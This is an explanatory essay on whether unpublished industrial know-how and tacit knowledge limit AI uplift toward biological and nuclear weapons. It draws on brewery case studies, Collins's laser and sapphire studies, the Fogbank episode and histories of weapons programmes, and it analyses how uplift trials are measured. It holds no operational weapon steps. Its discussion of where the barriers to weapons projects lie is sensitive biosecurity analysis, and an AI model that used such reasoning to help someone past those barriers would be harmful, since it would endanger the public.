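# Unpublished industrial know-how as a limit on AI help with dangerous capabilities

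## What would it mean for unpublished know-how to limit AI?

Industrial know-how is the practical knowledge that makes a production process work. Breweries, vaccine plants and chip factories all depend on it, but companies publish only part of what they know. The rest is in their records, the habits of skilled staff and the way teams work together. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on public text, so their training data leaves out some of what an industry knows how to do.

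Safety researchers care about the gap because a lack of know-how may also keep a malicious person from making a working weapon. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that how much this changes the real danger remains very uncertain. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the hard part has always been the skill that comes from years at a laboratory bench beside someone experienced, since protocols have been published for decades. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models may already be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, though its evidence comes from tasks done at a computer.

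Both could be right, since "know-how" covers several things that behave quite differently. A brewery shows them without any danger.

### What a brewery knows

Sierra Nevada, a Californian company, has brewed its Pale Ale since 1980, and anyone can look up how to make it. The company's *Pale Ale Homebrew Recipe* (2018) lists two malts, one variety of hop, and the times and temperatures, in eight steps. It warns that equipment, suppliers and fermentation conditions make each attempt different, and advises homebrewers to brew the beer again, keep notes and adjust.

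The founder, Ken Grossman, brewed a five-gallon batch nearly every week in the year before the brewery opened and kept a log in a notebook. According to All About Beer Magazine (2016), he and his partner then threw out or gave away a dozen batches of Pale Ale before they sold any, because the batches were inconsistent. The company has put a page of the notebook online. A stranger with the full record of failures would know a good deal more than the recipe contains.

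Brewers also make adjustments that nobody writes down. A brewer might hear the boil change and ease off the heat, or smell a tank and give it another day, and the log for that batch might still read "boil normal". Some knowledge is held by the crew as a whole rather than by any one brewer. Every Friday, tasters at Sierra Nevada's two breweries, 2,600 miles apart, meet by video link, taste beers from both sites blind, and compare notes. They judge what counts as a mistake by their shared sense of how Pale Ale should taste.

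Sierra Nevada's second brewery, in Mills River, North Carolina, shows how much all this can add to a recipe. The brewery had the recipe, the records and the founder's son as co-manager. The company purified the local water and added minerals to match the water at the original brewery, and it divided the same lots of malt and hops between the two sites. *How Breweries Create Consistent Beer as They Open New Production Facilities* (Bernstein, 2016) quotes the brewmaster as saying, "We did everything right to the letter." The packaged beer still came out wrong, and the company dumped a lot of it. The cause was the tank that blends sugar into the beer before bottling, which the crew had set up differently from the one in California.

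The brewmaster of Green Flash, another Californian brewery, told Bernstein that an outsider with his recipe and ingredients would make a different beer, and he moved three of his brewers across the country permanently. Brewers benefit from sounding hard to copy, so the discarded beer and relocated staff are better evidence than the quotes, since both cost money.

### Private records and tacit knowledge

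The log and the brewer's ear are both unpublished, but someone can copy the log. It is a private record, meaning written know-how that an organisation keeps to itself. A thief could photograph it in an afternoon, and an AI company could license it and train on it next month. The brewer's ear is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holders have not put into words, or cannot. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into the unsaid, the bodily and the collective. To get the brewer's ear, a rival has to hire the brewer, train an apprentice, or find a way to turn what the brewer does into data.

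People confuse the two because a library search turns up neither. Economists have long complained about this confusion. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Cowan, David and Foray tried to clarify the word "tacit", and Kimble lays out their argument in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. They distinguish knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. The common error is to treat all unwritten knowledge as impossible to articulate. They also point out that a group may know its manual so well that no one ever opens it, so a visitor sees no manual and attributes the group's success to tacit skill. Grossman's test records are a loosely similar case. He told Good Beer Hunting that he had dug them out only recently, while researching a book, when Pale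 Ale was more than 30 years old.

AI developers also blur the line between unpublished and tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" whose questions require tracking down paper authors or knowing people in the field. This knowledge is well worth testing because it is unpublished, but if it can be printed as a multiple-choice answer, it has already been put into words. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to teach anyone a manual skill.

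The distinction is not sharp, though. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought that no text works without the reader's own skill. According to Kimble, he considered formulas and maps strictly meaningless without it. Only a brewer would know how to act on a log entry such as "slow start, roused the yeast". So a person who obtains private records may not be able to use them unless something else, possibly a model, can explain them.

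### How a model could come to have know-how

The most obvious way for know-how to reach a model is through training text, which contains more than recipes. Know-how gets into public text in scraps, years after the fact. The story of the badly set-up mixing tank was private to Sierra Nevada until a magazine printed it. When Oskar Blues, a Colorado brewery, opened its own plant in North Carolina, the brewers traced a musty bitterness in the beer to chlorine in the local water. WGBH's *Craft Brewers Tweak N.C. Water to Match Western Mountain Flavor* (2014) reported that they fixed it with a charcoal filter. Any model trained on those articles can suggest that a new brewer check the tank's setup and test the water for chlorine.

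Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a brewery's complete batch logs. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it documents to read when someone asks a question. Both methods require someone to have the records already.

A model can also work out some know-how without having read it. Oskar Blues found that its North Carolina beer tasted slightly more bitter than the Colorado version, although both had the same bitterness rating. It attributed the difference to elevation, since the new plant is nearly 2,800 feet lower. Water boils at a higher temperature at lower elevations, which changes how the boil affects the hops. Someone with that knowledge of physics and brewing chemistry could have predicted that moving the brewery would matter without seeing the company's files, though predicting the exact correction is harder.

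Inference can also start from records of behaviour, and here the evidence is more surprising. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, 320 snippets of maths tutoring. Each snippet ended in a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The researchers asked the model to describe how the experts were thinking, then gave its guidance to people who had never tutored maths. A comparison group got a framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. On a ten-point scale, people with no guidance scored 0.84 below the experts, those with the interview framework scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guidance were about level with the experts, at 0.09 above. Guidance that the model wrote without seeing the conversations worked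 no better than the interview framework.

This is evidence against a sharp division between records and tacit knowledge, because the experts' replies evidently contained things the experts had not managed to explain. The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The gain over the interview framework came from more caring replies, with no significant difference in usefulness, and GPT-4o did the main scoring (experienced tutors rated a sample as a check). More importantly, a tutoring reply is text, so the transcript records the entire performance, whereas a batch log records temperatures and times but not what the brewer smelled.

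The last route is experiment, which can replace the expert altogether. In *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, had a trained panel of 16 taste them all, and added 180,000 online reviews. They trained machine-learning models to predict from a beer's chemistry how much drinkers would like it, and used the models to identify compounds that seemed to make beer more appealing. When they added those compounds to commercial beers, tasters preferred the result. The team did this without brewers' secrets, but they needed a well-equipped laboratory, a tasting panel and many beers, and learning what to add to a finished beer did not teach them how to run a brewhouse.

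### What "uplift" measures

The usual word for a model's help is uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually internet search. In an invented example, 100 beginners use a search engine to try to brew a Pale Ale that Sierra Nevada's tasters would accept, and 5 succeed. Another 100 have a model as well, and 7 succeed.

This can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides performance with AI by performance without it, which here gives 7/5, or 1.4. The difference is 7% minus 5%, or 2 percentage points. "A 40% improvement" and "two more people in every hundred" describe the same result, and writers will probably use whichever version suits them.

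The ratio and the difference each leave out information. A rise from 50 successes to 70 per hundred people also has a ratio of 1.4, but 20 more people succeed. A rise from 0 to 2 has the same difference of 2 points, but its ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense in principle, but zero successes among 100 people is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 3%, so the infinite ratio may just reflect a small sample.

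Chance could also explain the original numbers. With groups of 100, the 95% confidence interval around that 2-point gain runs from roughly minus 5 to plus 9, so the trial could not show whether the model helped at all. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone. Their example is a ratio of 5, which here would mean 25 successful brewers instead of 7. A trial designed around that threshold could easily miss a ratio of 1.4, which might still matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying and each success were a catastrophe.

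Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute means help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement between model versions. The paper adds that the word presumes a positive effect, though a model can also make people perform worse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition should follow from an explicit account of the risk, with success measured at several points along the way. In the brewery example, the importance of the private log depends on what counts as success. Most beginners with a search engine will probably manage drinkable beer with little need for the log, but it may be most of what they need to make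 beer that the Friday panel cannot tell from the original.

### Whose limit?

The answer also depends on who is asking for help. In AI safety, a "novice" often has more training than the word suggests. For biology, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required novices to have completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology, and excluded anyone with a life sciences degree or equivalent experience. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The equivalent in brewing is a hobbyist who has made a few batches. Such a person lacks so much else that they may face many other obstacles before a company's private log would matter.

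A trained scientist is like a professional brewer from a rival firm, who has the skills and vocabulary and lacks only the know-how specific to this beer. Private records would help that brewer much more than they would help a novice. States are closer to Anheuser-Busch InBev, which by Bernstein's account makes Budweiser at 54 sites, flies in samples from around the world every month and runs a pilot brewery to test each year's crops. An organisation of that size can hire people and repeat experiments until it has the know-how, so a model may save it time without changing what it can eventually do. Bengio and colleagues report an open debate over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or makes the work possible for people with little, and trials with novices have so far given mixed results. A finding about novices, trained scientists or states does not carry over to the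 other two groups.

### Four conditions for a bottleneck

For unpublished know-how to limit what a given user can do with AI, four things must all be true of it:

1. The harmful result needs the know-how.
2. Public sources do not contain it.
3. Models cannot supply it another way, such as by inference or experiment.
4. The user cannot get it elsewhere, for instance from a colleague or through practice.

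Someone who needs a result only once, and roughly, might do without much of the know-how a company guards. Much of that know-how exists to get the same result every time, at low cost, for customers who notice differences. Even then, an exact match isn't always needed. When Stone, another Californian brewery, opened in Berlin, it wanted its beers to be recognisable but did not insist on an exact match, and some of its own staff liked the Berlin versions better. A reader who has worked with DNA made a similar objection beneath Olvera's essay, saying that most solutions require only basic coordination and familiarity with a pipette, and that first-year chemistry courses already teach the measurement pitfalls Olvera presents as expert judgement. If so, some supposedly tacit skill is not very demanding and is already taught publicly. Other know-how determines whether a process works at all, and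 no general argument can distinguish the two kinds.

The last two conditions have different consequences when they fail. If a model can infer the missing step, the know-how stops being a barrier and the model provides uplift. If the user could have asked a former brewer, the know-how was never a barrier, and a model that supplies it adds little except convenience.

Any piece of know-how stops being a bottleneck as soon as one of the four conditions fails, so a company's secrecy about something does not show that the secret holds anyone back. But a process depends on many pieces, and a single one that meets all four conditions can make it fail, as happened for a while with the mixing tank at Mills River. A model that has nine pieces out of ten may therefore leave its user with batches that have to be thrown away. The following sections examine these conditions, starting with why skilled people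 find it so hard to write down what they do.

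## Why can skilled work not simply be written down?

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that there are things we know but cannot tell. His usual example was a cyclist, who may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi explained that she attends to where she is going and knows the many small muscular movements she relies on only through their result. If she concentrated on the movements, she would wobble. So skilled people struggle to report the details of what they do, because doing it well means not attending to them.

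People can still find out the details. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that this may help in training. He also described experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, without being able to say which ones. People could easily notice the syllables once someone pointed them out. But he denied that a description is enough to pass on the skill. However good the instructions are, the pupil still has to work out how to follow them, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say.

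The medium also matters, because film can convey things that nobody has put into words. Polanyi told the story of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film that showed how he walked.

### Copying a laser

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday life and psychology, while Harry Collins studied what happened in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows British physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968, but the design stayed secret until 1970. The device was small, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It suited Collins's purpose because a working laser is good evidence that its builders have acquired the know-how.

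In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories involved. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by moving staff between the two. One visit was often not enough, and builders whose lasers failed telephoned or visited again. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

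Some of what the papers left out was simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a wire that runs from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench because it is heavy, which would make the wire too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would see the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

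In another case, the source laboratory gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this impossible. Two others succeeded with less exact shapes, one by filing them roughly from templates and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

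The study is stronger evidence that the papers lacked the know-how than that no paper could have contained it. The early articles were mostly claims to have built the laser first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for anyone else to do it. British laboratories competed with each other, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The people with working lasers also did not fully understand them (one had four conflicting theories of how the device worked), so they could hardly have explained them fully in print.

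A fairer test of written instructions was just starting when Collins published. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it. The laboratory first telephoned the article's authors to check the tolerances. Collins also conceded that a laboratory could always reinvent the laser on its own, and that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument.

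### The ringing crystal

Collins's second case, which took much longer, was a measurement that only one laboratory in the world could make (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001). A material's quality factor, or Q, describes how long it rings after being struck. Physicists wanted a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years, but nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

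To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the Q look too low. In 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group then tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal Checkhov had left behind, but never came close to a high reading. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and told them that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another one, and after a week of very long days they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

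Much of what the Glasgow group learned is easy to put into words. Checkhov accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, and used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He greased the silk with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group copied the ear method and found that only some people had the right skin for it, so they wrote entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" in their notebook.

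Some of this was already in print. The Russians' book says that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram showing a very short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. Collins calls this mismatched salience: the two sides are paying attention to different things. A reader can have the crucial sentence without knowing it is crucial, and an AI model could likewise have it in its training data and give it no special weight.

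Other parts were harder to state. Too much grease let the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip, and one experimenter could only say that there was "a feel for what's enough". The group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. They had also come to trust the Russians, despite never having seen them get a high reading, and that trust kept the group going through months of failure.

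Collins thought papers could convey some of this patience if scientists reported how hard an experiment was, such as by stating how many months and failed runs it took. Repeating the result also did not always require personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported doing so independently, using tungsten wire. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge, so the delay does not measure the strength of tacit knowledge. Western scientists also had weak ties with Russian ones and suspected that the Russians might simply have special crystals.

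### Could text, pictures or a conversation carry it?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from putting it into words. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but someone is keeping it secret or has not realized that the learner needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work, like the cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by living among its members. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. Collins said in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, that his earlier work had confused the three kinds and that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational.

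The laser is weak evidence that machines cannot acquire know-how from text, because the relational knowledge involved can be written down once someone realises what to write. A photograph would have shown the frame that held up the capacitor, and a video of Checkhov at work would have shown the short thread. A learner can also ask questions in conversation, but visitors to the laser builders often did not know what to ask, and some of their hosts took advantage of that.

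An AI model is in some ways like the go-betweens who had all the details of the laser but had never built it. But a model has been trained on many builders' accounts and on the physics of why a long wire causes trouble, so the failure of two go-betweens in the 1970s is weak evidence about what a model can do.

Somatic knowledge is different because the learner has to practise, whatever the medium. Text can describe a movement and video can show it done correctly, but neither conveys how hard to press. Conversation helps most during practice, when a coach can correct mistakes as they happen. Olvera notes that AI systems can already give real-time video feedback on laboratory technique. The limit also applies to people rather than machines. Collins (2007) argued that when knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body and brain, this does not prevent it from being built into a machine,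 since the machine need not work the way a body does.

Collins's real doubts about machines concern collective knowledge. One example is the rule against walking too close to other people in the street. To follow it, you need to know what counts as too close, which varies with the place and the crowd, and any further rule would also need interpreting. Books and films can supply thousands of past cases, but someone still has to judge each new one. Collins held that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he added that he was not making a prophecy.

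Language models have since given reason to doubt this view. In the sapphire paper, Collins used speaking one's native language in acceptable phrases as his example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Models now do this after training mostly on text. They seem to have picked up a good deal of collective knowledge from societies' huge written record, without anyone making the rules explicit. But a small team may leave hardly any written record, so this does not show that a model can predict what one factory's night shift would accept as a good batch.

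### The baker and the bread machine

Management writers have been more optimistic. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued in the 1990s that firms create knowledge by converting it back and forth between tacit and explicit forms, and that a good firm gets its skilled people to put what they know into words. Their best-known case is a home bread-making machine. The first prototype made poor bread, so the developers studied how a master baker kneaded dough. According to Nonaka and Takeuchi, the developers then built the baker's tacit knowledge into the machine and its manual.

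If this is right, most unwritten know-how just hasn't been written down yet, and a firm could record it with enough interviews. The management scholar Stephen Gourlay disputed this in a critique whose abstract is reproduced in *Gourlay on Tacit Knowledge* (Klein, 2006). He found that all the evidence for the conversions had a simpler explanation, and he objected that the theory leaves out knowledge that is inherently tacit. Collins similarly thinks Nonaka and Takeuchi deal only with relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words with a bit more effort.

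For *The bread-making machine* (2007), Collins and a colleague also tested the example by making bread with and without the machine and comparing the actions involved. Collins later said that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. People make that judgment using standards they share with other people who eat bread.

Collins's objection seems right as a point about knowledge, but the owner of a bread machine can still make bread without learning to knead. Collins lists this kind of packaging, which he calls "turnkey", among the ways difficult procedures become routine. Know-how can therefore stay tacit forever and still stop limiting AI, if someone finds a way to get the result without it.

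Pinch (2013), a sociologist who had worked with Collins, questioned some of Collins's empirical examples and the conclusions Collins drew from them. The laser and sapphire studies describe in detail a few laboratories working at the limit of what was technically possible, so they cannot show how often missing tacit knowledge stops ordinary work.

### Hard to state, easy to learn

Cycling is Polanyi's standard example of something nobody can put into words, and most children learn it. In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built an argument on that difference. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others, accept that taxonomies like Collins's explain why some knowledge is hard to articulate. But they say that anyone assessing risk should ask how hard a skill is to acquire, and whether the result depends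 on it at all. They arrange laboratory skills along a spectrum:

| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring and moving liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
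| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They call the easy end of the range routine execution and the hard end expert judgement, and they think people exaggerate the barrier by using one name for all of it. The sapphire study supports their general point. Balancing on a bicycle is hard to put into words but quick to learn. Western laboratories took years to learn to "use pork fat and a very short thread", even though that instruction is easy to state. So knowing that a skill is tacit tells you little about how long it will delay someone.

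Some of Olvera's evidence also fits the spectrum better than it fits her own conclusion. She reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at pipetting (transferring small, exact amounts of liquid) before it works, but 50 attempts might take only a couple of afternoons.

The evidence for the easy end is weaker than it looks, though. Jia and colleagues cite an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biology competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These figures show that many people can learn basic laboratory work. But most of them had teachers, working equipment and someone to explain what went wrong, and we hear only about the home laboratories that succeeded, so this evidence doesn't show how many people tried alone and gave up. The times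 in the table appear to be the scientists' own estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They deserve some weight, but timing beginners would provide better evidence.

A list of separate skills can also make a long process look easier than it is. If a worker gets each step of a 20-step process right 95% of the time, she will complete all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. If she notices every mistake at once and can repeat each step once, her chance of success rises to about 95%. Her skill at each step is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from noticing mistakes. The SecureBio spectrum estimates that this ability takes weeks to months to learn for familiar failures and years for new ones.

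Jia and colleagues' largest assumption, which they state near the start, is that the simplest route to causing harm needs only foundational laboratory skills. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, but counting biology graduates cannot show whether it is true.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, disagrees with this whole approach. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), she criticises analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a set of tips that experts could put into words. Drawing largely on the history of weapons programmes, she argues that teams hold communal knowledge that no single member has and that tends to disappear when the team splits up, and that workers have to adapt any protocol to local water, equipment and expertise. SecureBio's definition is broader than the one she criticises, since it includes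 muscle memory and intuition. The main disagreement is over how much of the hard end of the spectrum a dangerous project would need, and she thinks it would need a great deal.

Most industrial know-how is also towards the hard end. Moving a process to a new building or a larger tank means adjusting it to local conditions and diagnosing faults that nobody has written up, as the Mills River brewers had to do with their mixing tank. Even if SecureBio is right that beginners can learn basic technique in weeks, this kind of know-how could remain as scarce as before.

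The skills that take longest to learn are not necessarily the hardest for a model to supply. Steady hands take only days or weeks of practice, but a model cannot provide them. Diagnosis may take years to learn, but much of it can happen in conversation, so a beginner can consult an expert instead of becoming one. The laser builders did this when they telephoned a successful laboratory after a failure. The expert still depends on what the caller reports. For example, an expert could have explained in a minute why a laser didn't work, if the caller had thought to mention that the capacitor was on the bench.

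## Did missing know-how hold back past weapons programmes?

A country building weapons in secret usually can't telephone a laboratory that has already succeeded, as the laser builders could, and several have had to work from documents or start with nothing. Their histories are the nearest thing to a real-world test of whether missing know-how can hold back a dangerous project. The test is poor in some ways because there have been few such programmes, much about them is still secret, and they had other troubles, such as war damage, bad management or a shortage of materials.

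### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued against the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, saying that the world could do it at least partly. The physics would stay in the textbooks after disarmament, but designing a weapon also takes judgement that designers learn from older colleagues. If every country stopped designing weapons for two generations or so, nobody would be left to teach it. A country could still build a bomb after that, but the work would be closer to inventing it again than to copying it.

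The definition of tacit knowledge quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* includes know-how that people could have written down. So during a long gap in weapons work, people would lose both knowledge that nobody can put into words and knowledge that nobody bothered to record.

Some of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plans for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected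 to be trivial.

The physics known in 1943 was far from enough to build a bomb. This is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, though, because much of what Los Alamos learned was ordinary data that nobody had collected before, and a spy could pass it on once the laboratory had written it down.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's story about the film, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, which Soviet designers set out to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, even though Stalin gave the work top priority and his physicists were among the best in Europe. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, but it took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly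 different design.

Neither delay is easy to interpret. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how many of the four years were due to missing know-how. The British delay is hard to explain by missing know-how, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. If know-how travels with people, Britain should have had a head start. Perhaps each scientist brought home only a fragment, or perhaps Britain was mainly short of money and materials.

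MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had written much of their knowledge into computer programs, some of them up to a million lines long. The designers insisted that using the programs still required human judgement. They may well have been right, but they also had a reason to stress how hard they were to replace, because their profession was shrinking. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and had only a few dozen fully experienced designers left.

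MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that later builders know a bomb is possible, have some idea how hard the job is, and can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. The two sociologists also could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude but workable device reasonably quickly by a simpler route. Their argument therefore supports the claim that missing know-how holds back the reliable weapons that major states want, but it is much weaker for anyone who would settle for less.

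The political scientist Nick Ritchie has since taken the idea of uninvention further. His *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part.

### Remaking Fogbank

The United States once lost some of its own weapons know-how. In the 1980s the government made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its warheads. It then stopped and later dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material because it had kept few records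 and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

NNSA anticipated the problem. It estimated that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process, and it planned to build the new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material as a fallback. It then dropped the substitute, reasoning that it had made Fogbank before and could do so again, and moved money from the pilot plant to other projects. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

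GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, but only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million went on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby. The auditors mostly blamed management. They noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the whole programme was delayed, and that the agency had cautioned in its own review of an earlier project against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

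In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for FOGBANK and said that any new production line for a complex material runs into trouble. But it admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made the job harder.

The dates suggest that the lost know-how caused only a modest delay. NNSA had planned to open the plant in March 2005, but it must have opened about a year late, around the spring of 2006. The agency later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about two years after the plant opened, which is as long as it had originally allowed for relearning the process. Some of that time would have gone on starting up a new plant anyway. So an organisation with national laboratories, a pilot plant and plenty of money needed about two years at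 most to recover a process it had once run routinely. A poorer organisation would presumably have needed longer.

Los Alamos scientists later explained that the original process had left an impurity in the material, and that a later step had depended on it. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly, which made the product worse. Apparently nobody in the 1980s realised that the impurity mattered, so nobody wrote it down, and interviewing every operator would not have revealed it. This kind of missing knowledge doesn't fit neatly under either "private records" or "tacit knowledge". The operators' old habits might still have saved the project if the new plant had copied the original purification exactly, even without knowing why it mattered. Once the team understood the cause, they could measure and control the impurity, and the knowledge became part of a specification.

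### What biological weapons scientists remembered

Two researchers, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, have done the most to argue that missing know-how was the main obstacle to biological weapons. Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* criticises American threat assessments for concentrating on materials and published techniques while neglecting how laboratories get things to work. She studied Soviet weapons work and modern experiments in open science, and found that even skilled laboratories relied on hands-on knowledge that their papers left out. The two researchers also worked together on *The Anthrax Diaries*, a study of biological warfare, so their conclusions are not entirely independent.

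Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s with leading virologists from a nearby university. They had never worked on weapons, and they took about five years to learn the work even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The American programme had no such teachers when it began, although it could call on scientists from Harvard and MIT. Its veterans told her that it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough about the agents they were working on.

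The comparison is weak evidence that good teachers save fifteen years. The Soviet institute started about three decades later, when biology had advanced a great deal, and "we felt we knew enough" is very vague.

In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she compares what five programmes spent with what they got for it.

| Programme | Duration | Reported spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several working weapons, but little from its later work on engineered agents |
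| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

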